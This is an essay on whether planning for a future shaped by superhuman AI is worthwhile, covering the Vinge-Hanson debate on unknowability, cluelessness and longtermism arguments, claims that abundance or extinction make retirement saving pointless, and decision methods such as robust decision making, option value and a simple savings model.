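The programmer Hal Finney argued on the mailing list that even insects can predict some of what people do (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Butterflies don't understand anything in our sense, but their instincts give them a working model of their surroundings. They avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would catch them. Lice, fleas and roaches have done well by living near humans. Finney suggested that people might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

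The insects' success is less reassuring than it looks. Insects can predict simple things about us that help them day to day, but not the decisions that wipe out a colony. A roach's instincts work as long as people behave much as they did before, and they did not prepare roaches for the first insecticide. Avoiding people does not protect a butterfly when they decide to pave its meadow.

Sandberg warned, in a passage that the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick quoted, that many discussions of the singularity close with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after it, "ending all further inquiry" just as religious believers do when they appeal to the will of God. He was criticizing one version of the idea, in which people turn into something completely unknowable, and he thought it made many people feel helpless. Hanson gave Vinge a similar warning, saying that the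 word "unknowable" had stopped a great many smart people from thinking past a certain point and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anybody who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans instead.

The warning isn't evidence that anyone can foresee the future, but people who stop analyzing a question because they have decided analysis is useless will never find out whether they were wrong.

### How far Vinge retreated

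Vinge opened his reply by reducing his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He dropped the phrase "completely unknowable." He said his critics usually doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind, whereas this group mostly objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He called his new wording a "mild form of the claim" and thought it was still very credible.

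Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson on the goldfish comparison. His intuition still favored the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He described a superhuman mind that people could partly imagine. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person, while a vastly more complex set of processes underneath supplied extraordinarily good intuition. People already rely on mental processes they aren't conscious of, so such a mind would be an extension of their own situation.

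He attached a scenario from 1996 in which billions of linked minds merge for a big problem and split up again for small ones, much as companies do. The losers of a competition pass on what they know, much as bacteria exchange genes. The scenario is strange but fairly detailed. Vinge said in a later post that he liked this sort of speculation, though he usually acknowledged first that he had no business doing it.

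That post, dated September 16, 1998, also has the clearest evidence that Vinge didn't regard the future as closed to prediction. "For planning purposes", he wrote, he divided it into three cases: no recognizable singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human machine intelligence to something far beyond it. A hard one happens very quickly, and a soft one takes years or decades. If he had to bet, he would rank a very hard takeoff in a network of many small computing devices first, followed by no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. These forecasts cover only whether and how we reach the wall, so they are consistent with his claim that no one can see past it. But he had also told Hanson that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about what superhumans would be like was "a matter of life and death", which makes sense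 only if the speculation might be right.

Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge no longer meant "unknowable" literally, and he thought the remaining dispute was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years, their world is hard for us to envision. Vinge expected something comparable within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and objected that the record didn't fit. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much change in the rate of progress.

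Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to make a difference, which was a fair answer in 1998. Vinge didn't argue the point in detail. On September 16, Hanson gave up, complaining in another post that Finney and colleagues preserve that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

By 2008, Vinge had abandoned his argument that no one can foresee a world run by smarter minds, but he still believed its conclusion. In an interview that year, which David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more inclined than most people to think that nobody can see past the event horizon, and he returned to his goldfish analogy. The pessimistic argument about planning depends on this strong claim, which Vinge, its best-known advocate, could defend only as an intuition.

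### What a weaker mind can still foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the chess argument in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He believed that Garry Kasparov was a better player than another grandmaster, whom he called Mr. G. Yudkowsky wasn't good enough at chess to tell their play apart, so he would guess the same next move for either man. But his belief still let him predict that Kasparov would win, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky has also used the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

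Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player is rated d points above another, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91, and one rated 800 points above has an expected score of 0.99. Someone who has never played chess can use the formula. As the gap widens, the result becomes easier to predict, even though a weak player finds it harder to predict the stronger player's moves.

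To make this forecast, though, the spectator has to know that Kasparov is trying to win and that his opponent is weaker. Between two equal champions, the formula gives 0.5. And because a win can take countless forms, a spectator who knows that Kasparov will win still can't tell whether a particular pawn will be on the board at the end. In a world run by superhuman minds, people would be more like the pawns than the spectators.

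Bostrom thought people might know the goals of superhuman minds because people would create them. The creators could influence what the machines value, and the machines would have the technology to remake the world accordingly. He therefore expected the future to follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to the state of the world that best satisfies some value influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. In 1998 he wrote that it would take a serious mistake for a machine to end up with values its makers didn't intend. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about how easily that mistake could happen. Until builders can reliably give a machine the goals they intend, the track hypothesis narrows the range of possible futures much less than he hoped.

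Bostrom thought that if several independent superhuman agents competed, economic reasoning would let us predict some of their behavior without special knowledge of their goals. For example, an economist can predict that competing firms will cut costs without knowing how they will do it. But Bostrom suspected there might not be several such agents.

Physics sets limits that apply even to machines nobody has designed. In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen gave the example of quantum cloning. Two groups of researchers showed in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Bostrom likewise used the speed of light when he predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of it. Such limits are dependable but very loose. Kurzweil's estimate of what the whole universe could compute is 10^74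 times his 2005 estimate for a human brain, and almost any future a planner could worry about falls between the two.

Nielsen also sensibly argued that people predict an event when they consider some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. By that standard, the future would be totally unpredictable only if people had no grounds to think any outcome more likely than another, and Nielsen found it ridiculous to suppose they would be that ignorant.

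People can't foresee the methods of smarter minds, because of the chess argument, or their inventions, because of Popper's. They also can't foresee what life would feel like in a world run by such minds. Bostrom imagined that superhuman minds might rearrange the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible. People might know this and still be unable to work out what the arrangement would look like, and they would have no idea what its blissful experiences felt like. He accepted that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he added that ordinary people could still usefully predict many aspects of how posthumans behave.

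## Three arguments that planning for such a future is worthless

Bostrom objected in 1998 that if the singularity were totally unpredictable, people would have no reason to try to steer it, but a pessimist can accept that and conclude that steering is pointless. Other people reach the same conclusion while claiming to know a lot about the future. Some expect machines to make everyone so rich that nobody will need savings, and others expect machines to kill everyone before a plan can do any good.

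### Ignorance

The argument from ignorance goes like this:

1. A plan for the far future is worth making only if somebody has more reason to expect good from it than harm.
2. Nobody can foresee what any present act will do to the world after the singularity.
3. So nobody has more reason to expect good than harm from any plan for that world.
4. So no such plan is worth making.

The conclusion follows if people have no evidence at all about what a plan will do, but it no longer follows if they have even a little. Somebody who thinks a treaty is slightly more likely to help than to hurt has a reason to sign it, and when the stakes are high, even a slight reason can justify signing. Vinge offered only an intuition to support the claim that people could know nothing at all.

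Philosophers have a version of the argument that doesn't depend on superhuman minds. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows partly from the pause. These effects will almost certainly matter more than the old lady's crossing, and nobody can foresee them.

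G. E. Moore suggested in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart later argued, that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of altered lives probably grows with each generation. Others hope that the good and bad effects cancel out, and she answers with the mathematics of random walks. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit with equal chance, the total's average distance from zero grows from about 80 units after 10,000 effects to about 800 after a million.

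She therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that an act will turn out better than the alternative. But people can still choose sensibly by comparing expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her at the curb does. These possibilities cancel out, so helping her has the higher expected value because it gets her across the street safely.

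Ignorance about the far future doesn't favor doing nothing, because doing nothing also has unforeseeable effects. This answers much of the argument from ignorance. A flood wall keeps a city's streets dry for decades, whatever its effects after 2100. The argument would still succeed against a plan whose only benefits come after the point where we can predict anything.

James Lenman objected to this kind of reasoning in 2000, as Greaves explains, because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favors any of them. This principle can lead to contradictions. Suppose somebody is about to take a book off a shelf, and you know only that its cover has a single color. If you divide the possibilities into red and not red, red gets a probability of one half. If you divide them into ten different colors, red gets a tenth.

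Greaves thinks this discredits only an unrestricted version of the principle. People who know nothing about a coin rightly give heads a probability of one half, and statisticians interpreting medical trials usually start by treating the possibilities alike. She can't say exactly where the principle holds, but she thinks helping the old lady is a clear case, since each story has an exact counterpart. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between harmless and serious cases and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes. If so, the problem is just as bad for the choice to help an old lady, so it gives no special reason to stop planning for the far future.

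In the cases that Greaves does find serious, the evidence isn't symmetrical. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children the nets save, who each gain perhaps 60 years of life. But saving children also changes the size of the population for decades, and there are reasonable arguments both that this does harm and that it does good. This effect could be bigger than the one the evaluators count. There is no agreed way to weigh such different arguments, and giving each side 50 percent would be arbitrary.

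Planners who worry about superhuman AI often can't tell whether their work will help or do harm. Research that makes AI systems safer may prevent a disaster, or it may reassure companies enough that they build dangerous systems sooner.

Greaves explores the idea that a reasonable person in such a case holds a range of probabilities. Suppose a donor can only narrow the chance that population growth does good to between 30 and 70 percent. Buying nets looks best at one end of the range, and keeping the money looks best at the other. Under a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless one alternative beats it at every point in the range, so the donor may do either. Under a restrictive rule, an act is impermissible if an alternative beats it at any point in the range, so the donor may do neither. The restrictive rule is hard to follow because the donor has to do something, and neither rule makes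 refusing to plan the better choice.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends a strong version of the problem. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a commenter objected that similar arguments seem to apply to looking after one's own interests, yet nobody takes them as permission to wander blindly into the road. The objection works well for roads, where the danger is close and obvious, but less well for decisions about the year 2100, when nobody can foresee the dangers.

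### How fast a difference fades

People may know something about a plan's effects without knowing them well. In that case, they may be able to influence the future for the better, but their influence fades. Tarsney quantifies this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their acts might affect the far future.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs in poor countries can save a life for about $3,000, so the money would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 healthy years at 30 years per life. The alternative is to reduce the risk of human extinction, for example by paying for research on pandemics. He counts only the benefits of this second option that come more than 1,000 years from now.

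He assumes that if everybody worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10^16 hours. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of those hours, or two trillionths, so it raises the chance of survival by

p = 0.01 × 2 × 10^−12 = 2 × 10^−14

Tarsney thinks this is far too low, and uses it to make the test hard.

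Later events can wipe out the difference that the money makes. Humanity might survive the 1,000 years and then destroy itself. Or, if it had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. After either event, the spending no longer matters. If such "nullifying events" happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The value of the spending is then

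p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where v(t) is the value of having a civilization in year t, and the integral adds up all the years until the universe can no longer support one.

Suppose people never leave the solar system and continue to live a total of six billion healthy years each year. Multiplying that by p gives an expected gain of 0.00012 healthy years annually, which takes 83 million years to add up to 10,000. The research therefore beats the health programs only if nullifying events happen less often than about once in 83 million years, a rate of 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney calls that threshold extremely demanding, since the rate at which other intelligent species evolve on Earth might alone exceed it.

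If people instead spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the threshold rises to 0.000135 a year, or about one event in 7,400 years. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programs.

| Average time between nullifying events | People stay in the solar system | People settle other stars |
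|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

Nobody knows the right row or column, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty favors the research. Suppose somebody thinks there is one chance in a thousand that people will settle the stars and, if they do, one in a thousand that nullifying events will happen only once in a million years. The chance of both is one in a million, and multiplying it by the 47 million in the bottom row still gives 47.

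This result makes Tarsney uneasy because the million dollars has only two chances in 100 trillion of making any difference, and most of its value comes from futures that are themselves unlikely. On some reasonable views, the advantage could rest on a combined probability of 10^−18 or less, and people who refuse to act on such tiny probabilities can reject the conclusion. More generous assumptions make the problem smaller. If $1 million cuts the risk by one part in ten billion and the solar system eventually supports 100 times as much well-being as now, the research still comes out ahead when r is 0.006 a year, or about a 45 percent chance of a nullifying event per century. Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but not fatal. His calculations require a single probability for each possibility, though, so they don't settle cases like the bed nets, where nobody can say whether an effect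 is good or bad.

Most planners aren't concerned with the year 3000, and the same formula gives much better odds for nearer dates. With one nullifying event per century on average, a difference made in 2026 has a 58 percent chance of lasting until 2080. The singularity could be an unusually big nullifying event that undoes most of what people had arranged. If it had a 90 percent chance of wiping out a plan's effects, the plan would keep a tenth of its expected value after the singularity. It would lose all of that value only if the chance were 100 percent, and someone who claims to know nothing about the world after the singularity can't justify that figure.

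### Choices that are hard to undo

In Tarsney's model, a good outcome is worth most when both it and its alternative tend to last. Ordinary reforms do badly on this measure because a later government can repeal a good law, or might have passed the same law anyway. But some decisions may become locked in, so that nobody can reverse them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could compress a century of technical progress into a decade. They list concentration of power and lock-in of values among the "grand challenges" of such a period. For example, a ruler with machines that never tire, defect or retire might not need loyal soldiers or officials, and so might never lose power.

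One argument against planning is that a superhuman AI that does what people want would solve such problems better, so we can leave them to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider when that is safe, and they give several reasons not to wait. Some challenges will arise before such an AI exists, some opportunities to act will close early, early decisions will set precedents, and some preparations take a long time to work.

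This reply makes planning easier, because planners don't have to picture life in 2080. They need to know only which decisions people will soon make and which of those will be hard to reverse. Vinge took this approach when he advised people to shape the singularity's initial conditions.

Lock-in would make the effects of a plan last whether the plan was good or bad. People still have to know which outcomes to aim for, and on many questions they don't. Tarsney also suggests that people may understand societies too poorly to recognize which features are about to become permanent. He expects changes to institutions and values to be easier to undo than extinction. Still, some cases are fairly easy to judge, since few people would prefer a permanent dictatorship to a government that their grandchildren could replace.

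### Abundance

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, dismisses one common kind of planning because he thinks he knows what is coming. On the *Moonshots* podcast in January 2026 he told people not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away, because "It won't matter." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, sets out his reasons, which amount to this argument:

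1. Within 10 or 20 years, AI and robots will produce more goods and services than anybody can use.
2. Everybody will be able to have as much of them as they want.
3. People save so that they can later buy things they otherwise couldn't have.
4. So there is no point in saving for that time.

Musk predicts that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and that humanoid robots will eventually outnumber people. He also predicts a universal income that lets people have whatever they want, including better medical care than anyone can get now. According to *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* (2026), he said on a podcast that saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". That condition is too weak, because the robots could arrive as he describes but belong to a few thousand people. Savings would become useless only if the robots' output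 were also shared.

According to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish news report, Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School's pension research center responded to Musk that growing wealth from AI hardly guarantees that everyone will get some. People without savings would suffer most if Musk turned out to be wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of American adults had enough set aside to cover three months of expenses.

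The economist Allison Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, calls herself an AI optimist but still thinks people should save. She considers several futures. AI might resemble railroads and electricity, which transformed life without an abrupt jump in growth. American growth averaged just under 2 percent a year between 1850 and 1929. In that case, the stock market would do well, but not well enough to make up for how little Americans save. Or AI might be unlike anything before it and cure cancer, so people would live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. They would still want human company and care, and caregivers' wages would probably rise. Or AI might disappoint, leaving investors with data centers that don't pay off and a market that takes years to recover.

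Schrager's futures are more likely than Musk's, but they don't rebut his argument, because he imagines machines that can do everything, while her best case has human caregivers whose time is scarce and expensive. Her stronger point is that nobody knows which future will arrive, and savings protect people against the worse ones.

The essayist Rudolf Laine accepts Musk's premise that AI will do nearly all the work that people now get paid for, but concludes that money will matter more than ever. Money can easily buy factories, but at present it is hard to buy talent, because gifted people are rare, hard to identify and often not for sale. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Musk started SpaceX and gave it much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. A brilliant AI, by contrast, could be copied for anybody who could pay to run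 it.

People who live by their wages would lose their main source of power. Laine thinks that modern states treat their citizens well partly because a strong economy needs educated, prosperous workers, who can also go on strike. Once machines do the work, a guaranteed income would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls them. He also sees little reason in history to expect inequality to fall much, since its largest past reductions came from wars, revolutions, state collapses and epidemics.

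Laine fears a comfortable world in which nobody can rise, because the people who owned capital when the machines arrived keep their lead forever. He doesn't predict general poverty. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad, 16 doublings of that wealth would be enough to give everybody on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take only a few years if the economy doubled every few months.

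Laine's argument shows that output and ownership are different things, which defeats the claim that savings are sure to be useless. It does much less to show that ordinary savings will be valuable. A government that no longer needed its citizens might not respect their retirement accounts, and a modest account might buy very little influence in a world of trillionaires. Laine urges people to attempt something ambitious now, while the future order is unsettled, rather than devote their lives to piling up money.

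### Extinction

The most drastic argument against planning is that nobody will be around to benefit:

1. Superhuman AI will probably kill everyone within the next decade or two.
2. A plan that pays off after that is worthless if everybody is dead.
3. So giving things up now for the sake of later decades is a bad bet.

Some people act on this argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in a podcast interview of October 21, 2026 that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years, according to *Expert na umělou inteligenci přestal spořit na důchod*, a Czech news report on Centrum.cz. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 50 percent. Wong (2025) had reported his decision the year before in the *Atlantic* article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*.

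Business Insider then asked six AI safety experts about their money, and Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarizes the answers. David Krueger, who directs the nonprofit Evitable, believes that AI has a more than 50 percent chance of causing human extinction, possibly within five years. According to Dagens PS, he spends no time planning for retirement, has turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry and has chosen not to have children. The four experts other than Krueger and Soares still save or have left their financial plans unchanged.

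- **Roman Yampolskiy**, a computer scientist, puts the risk of extinction at 99.9 percent over the next century unless humanity fundamentally changes course. He saves as much as he can, because he would rather not be poor in the remaining 0.1 percent of cases.
- **Zvi Mowshowitz**, founder of the policy nonprofit Balsa Research, puts the risk of a catastrophe or extinction at about 70 percent in his lifetime. He plans for retirement partly for his family's security and his own peace of mind.
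- **Adam Gleave**, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, puts the risk at 15 percent over several decades. He saves more than he used to, because he thinks AI may take away his ability to earn a living.
- **Andreas Kirsch**, formerly of Google DeepMind, considers extinction possible but has not changed his conservative investments.

Soares and Yampolskiy believe in roughly the same danger, although their figures look different, and they have drawn opposite conclusions about retirement accounts. A 50 percent risk in each decade would leave humanity a one in 1,024 chance of surviving ten decades, or about 0.1 percent, which is Yampolskiy's figure. At the same constant rate, humanity would have about a one-in-four chance of lasting another 20 years, which is a better reason for Yampolskiy to save than the one he gives. The danger is a reason to save less and enjoy more now, but the case for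 saving nothing also depends on how badly a person would mind surviving without money.

Nobody can be sure of the danger either. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) he says that anyone who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess". In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Centrum.cz cites, about 68 percent thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good results than bad ones. But between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad results, including extinction.

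Even if the danger is as large as Soares thinks, it undermines only plans that assume survival, and it makes plans to prevent extinction more valuable. In Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares says that extinction isn't inevitable and that he does everything he can to stop it, and he calls on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), takes a similar position. Its author had been asked how people could become more resilient in the age of AI, and objected that the question took their continued existence for granted.

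Skipping a retirement account can also be a plan. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he wasn't paying into his account because a catastrophe might come and he wanted the money to be easy to access.

### Why ignorance can't support the other two

Musk claims to know how much machines will produce and who will receive it, and Soares claims to know that everyone will probably be dead. The argument from ignorance cannot support either forecast, because if nobody can foresee anything past the singularity, nobody can rule out a world in which people survive, grow old and need money.

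The arguments from abundance and extinction can be combined. The online essay *Rational retirement plans* does this by assuming that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years. If it turns out badly, the essay argues, everyone will be dead and savings will be wasted. If it turns out well, technology will make each dollar buy so much well-being that an extra one will hardly matter. But even if a dollar buys more, an extra one matters little only to people who already have plenty. It would matter a great deal to someone who has lost their job and received nothing from the government. The essay therefore depends, like Musk's argument, on everyone getting a share. It also assumes there is no outcome between extinction and abundance. Someone who gives each of these a 45 percent chance, and everything else 10 percent, still has a reason to save for the other outcomes.

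A pessimist could argue that planning is useless if the future is unknowable, and also useless if it is knowable, because it then holds either plenty or death. But most people know a few things about the next 50 years and are ignorant of many others, and planning can help in that situation.

Believing that the future is unknowable changes how people act, whether or not the belief is true. In August 1999 Stewart Brand, writing for the Long Now Foundation, observed that people who expected the singularity already spoke of the near future in months and the distant future in years. They treated events decades ahead as unknowable, and so came to admire speed. "Haste switches from a vice to a virtue," he wrote, and conduct that people once called reckless becomes decisive.

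Brand gave no figures for this observation, but some later cases fit it. Sharon Korinek, whose husband Anton is an economist who studies AI, told Marketplace in 2023 that the couple weren't saving for their children's college and had decided to take an expensive extra vacation. They were acting on a forecast about the value of a degree rather than a belief that the future is unknowable, but their planning horizon had still shortened as Brand described.

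Not knowing the future is no reason to hurry, because somebody who couldn't tell good effects from bad would have just as much reason to wait. And if some of the choices people make on the way to the singularity will be hard to undo, those choices need the most time. Brand called the singularity a frightening prospect and assumed that people would somehow dodge it. He thought one way to do so was to warn about it early and begin to build in correctives.

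## How people can plan without a forecast

People had to plan without knowing the future long before anyone wrote about a singularity. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, contrasted roulette, where anyone can calculate the odds, with matters like the price of copper in twenty years, the position of wealthy people in 1970 or the prospect of a European war, which began two and a half years later. About these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." But he added that "the necessity for action and for decision compels us" to behave as if we did.

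Keynes thought people relied on habits to deal with uncertainty. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, trust that market prices already reflect what is coming, and copy one another. He warned that these habits have so little basis that they can collapse suddenly.

In a speech on November 14, 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower said, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything," a line he said he had heard long ago in the Army (Eisenhower Library). He was talking about emergencies, which by definition don't happen the way anyone planned. In the longer passage, reprinted in Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything*, Eisenhower says that the first thing to do in an emergency is to throw the plans out the window and start again, but that people who haven't been planning can't start intelligently.

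That explains why planning helps. It doesn't explain how to choose between plans when nobody can say which future is coming.

### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed one way to plan without a forecast at RAND, an American research institute. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to markets. Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how officials could use imperfect computer models to prepare for the next war instead of the last one.

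The three set out the method, robust decision making, in a book about planning for the next century. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, stop asking what the long-term future will bring and ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests. They designed the method for deep uncertainty, when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the possibilities are or how to value the outcomes. A policy that somebody has tuned to the likeliest future may fail as soon as a surprise arrives. So they look for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many futures. The work goes roughly like this:

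1. The planners list the actions open to them, the things they can't control, the ways in which the two might combine to produce results, and the standards they'll use to judge those results.
2. A computer turns the lists into hundreds, thousands or even millions of scenarios. Each scenario pairs one guess about how the world works with one strategy.
3. People study maps of the results and propose a strategy that seems to hold up nearly everywhere.
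4. The computer searches for scenarios in which that strategy does badly.
5. The planners revise the strategy, often by adding a rule for changing course later, and test it again.
6. Once they have a promising strategy, they try it against surprises and decide whether they can live with the risks that remain.

Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, stresses that all this computing serves to improve decisions, not predictions.

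The 2003 book applies the method to the question of how the world economy can keep growing through this century without wrecking the environment. A panel of RAND experts stood in for the people who would argue over such a policy. None of the strategies fixed in advance held up, but one that adjusted policy every year did. It set environmental milestones for the next ten years and changed policy as needed to reach them, unless the cost rose too high. This strategy performed well under four ways of ranking futures. The team then tested it against surprises that the panel invented. Lempert and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration that is not detailed enough for a government to act on.

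They also point to long plans that worked without a computer. In the late 1940s the United States and its allies set out to contain the Soviet Union until it collapsed from its own contradictions. Forty years later it did, though governments carried out the policy in ways its designers hadn't intended, and the world came close to nuclear war. The designers had no date for the collapse, but the policy could continue until it happened.

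A much smaller version of the method can be done on paper. The RAND team compares strategies by their regret, which is how far a strategy falls short of the best one for a given future. For example, someone deciding whether to save for retirement might consider three possible futures: technology changes slowly, AI takes most people's jobs and nobody shares the gains, or machines produce abundance for all, as Musk expects. The scores below are invented for illustration.

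| | Slow change | Lost jobs | Shared abundance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the person saves | 8 | 7 | 9 | |
| Score if the person doesn't save | 3 | 1 | 10 | |
| Regret from saving | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret from not saving | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Not saving scores highest under shared abundance, because the person has already enjoyed the money and loses nothing later. But the regret from saving in that future is only 1, while the regret from not saving is 5 or 6 in the other two, so a person who wants to minimize their largest possible regret will save.

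Somebody who prefers to weigh probabilities can use the same scores. If slow change is the only alternative to abundance, not saving gains 1 point under abundance and loses 5 under slow change, so it is the better bet only if abundance is more than 5/6 likely, or about 83 percent. If lost jobs are the only alternative, the threshold is 6/7, or about 86 percent. Extinction can be counted with abundance if dying with unspent savings also loses about a point. The person then has to judge only whether Musk's future and Soares's together are more than about 83 to 86 percent likely, which is far easier than settling on an exact probability for each.

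### Choices worth postponing

Somebody who expects to learn more soon can gain by delaying a choice that is hard to reverse. Economists call this gain option value, and Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked it out for land in 1974. A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but a flooded valley can't be restored. Uncertainty about the valley's future value is therefore a reason to wait, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices first, so it should expect the factory to earn more than its cost.

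Suppose a worker is considering a long training course, again with invented numbers. If demand for the skill lasts, the course is worth 100. If machines take over the work, the worker loses 60 in fees and forgone pay. At even odds, enrolling now is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20

Enrolling later costs an extra 10, but suppose that by then everybody can see whether the skill has a future. The worker enrolls only in the good case, so waiting is worth

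0.5 × (100 − 10) = 45

Waiting is better by 25. It would remain better until the chance of success passed 6/7.

The advantage of waiting depends on learning something in time. If the worker learned nothing by waiting, they would face the original gamble with 10 less to gain, and waiting would be worth only 10. With these numbers, waiting beats enrolling now if the chance of a clear answer is more than 2/7. The course might also close in the meantime, and if the chance of that is more than 5/9, enrolling now is better. Fast change makes waiting less attractive in both respects. In what Vinge called a hard takeoff, the answer might come too late to be useful.

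Doing nothing can also close off choices, so option value isn't always a reason to do nothing. For example, people who spend all their wages lose the choice of using that money later. Keynes gave a similar reason why people hold cash even though it earns nothing. He called the desire to hold it "a barometer of the degree of our distrust of our own calculations".

Governments face the same choice with technologies that might cause a disaster. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that if society can't reverse the decision to adopt such a technology, it should adopt it gradually, taking a "wait-and-see" approach (cited in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*).

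### How much to save when savings may prove useless

The regret table includes only saving and not saving, but most people can also save a little less. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire, then saving that percentage of what you would otherwise have saved. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If you put the chance at 50 percent, you would save half the usual amount. The author calls the post a draft and suspects the right figure is somewhat higher.

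A simple model shows how much higher. Divide adult life into two equal stretches, work and retirement. A worker earns 1 in the first stretch, saves a share s and spends the rest. Savings earn no interest. There is a chance p that they prove useless, because everyone is either dead or rich. Assume too that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so that doubling what people spend adds the same amount whether they are rich or poor. The worker then picks s to make this as large as possible:

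ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) ln(s)

At the best value of s, moving one more dollar from spending to saving would do as much harm now as it does good later, on average. That condition is 1/(1 − s) = (1 − p)/s, and it gives

s = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

| Chance that savings prove useless | Share of income to save | Percentage of the usual amount | The forum post's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
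| 25% | 43% | 86% | 75% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 18% | 10% |

At p = 0.5, the worker should save two-thirds of the usual amount, but the rule gives only half. It leaves out that people who save less would be poorer in old age, so each dollar would matter more to them then. When p is high, people who follow the rule save little more than half of what they should.

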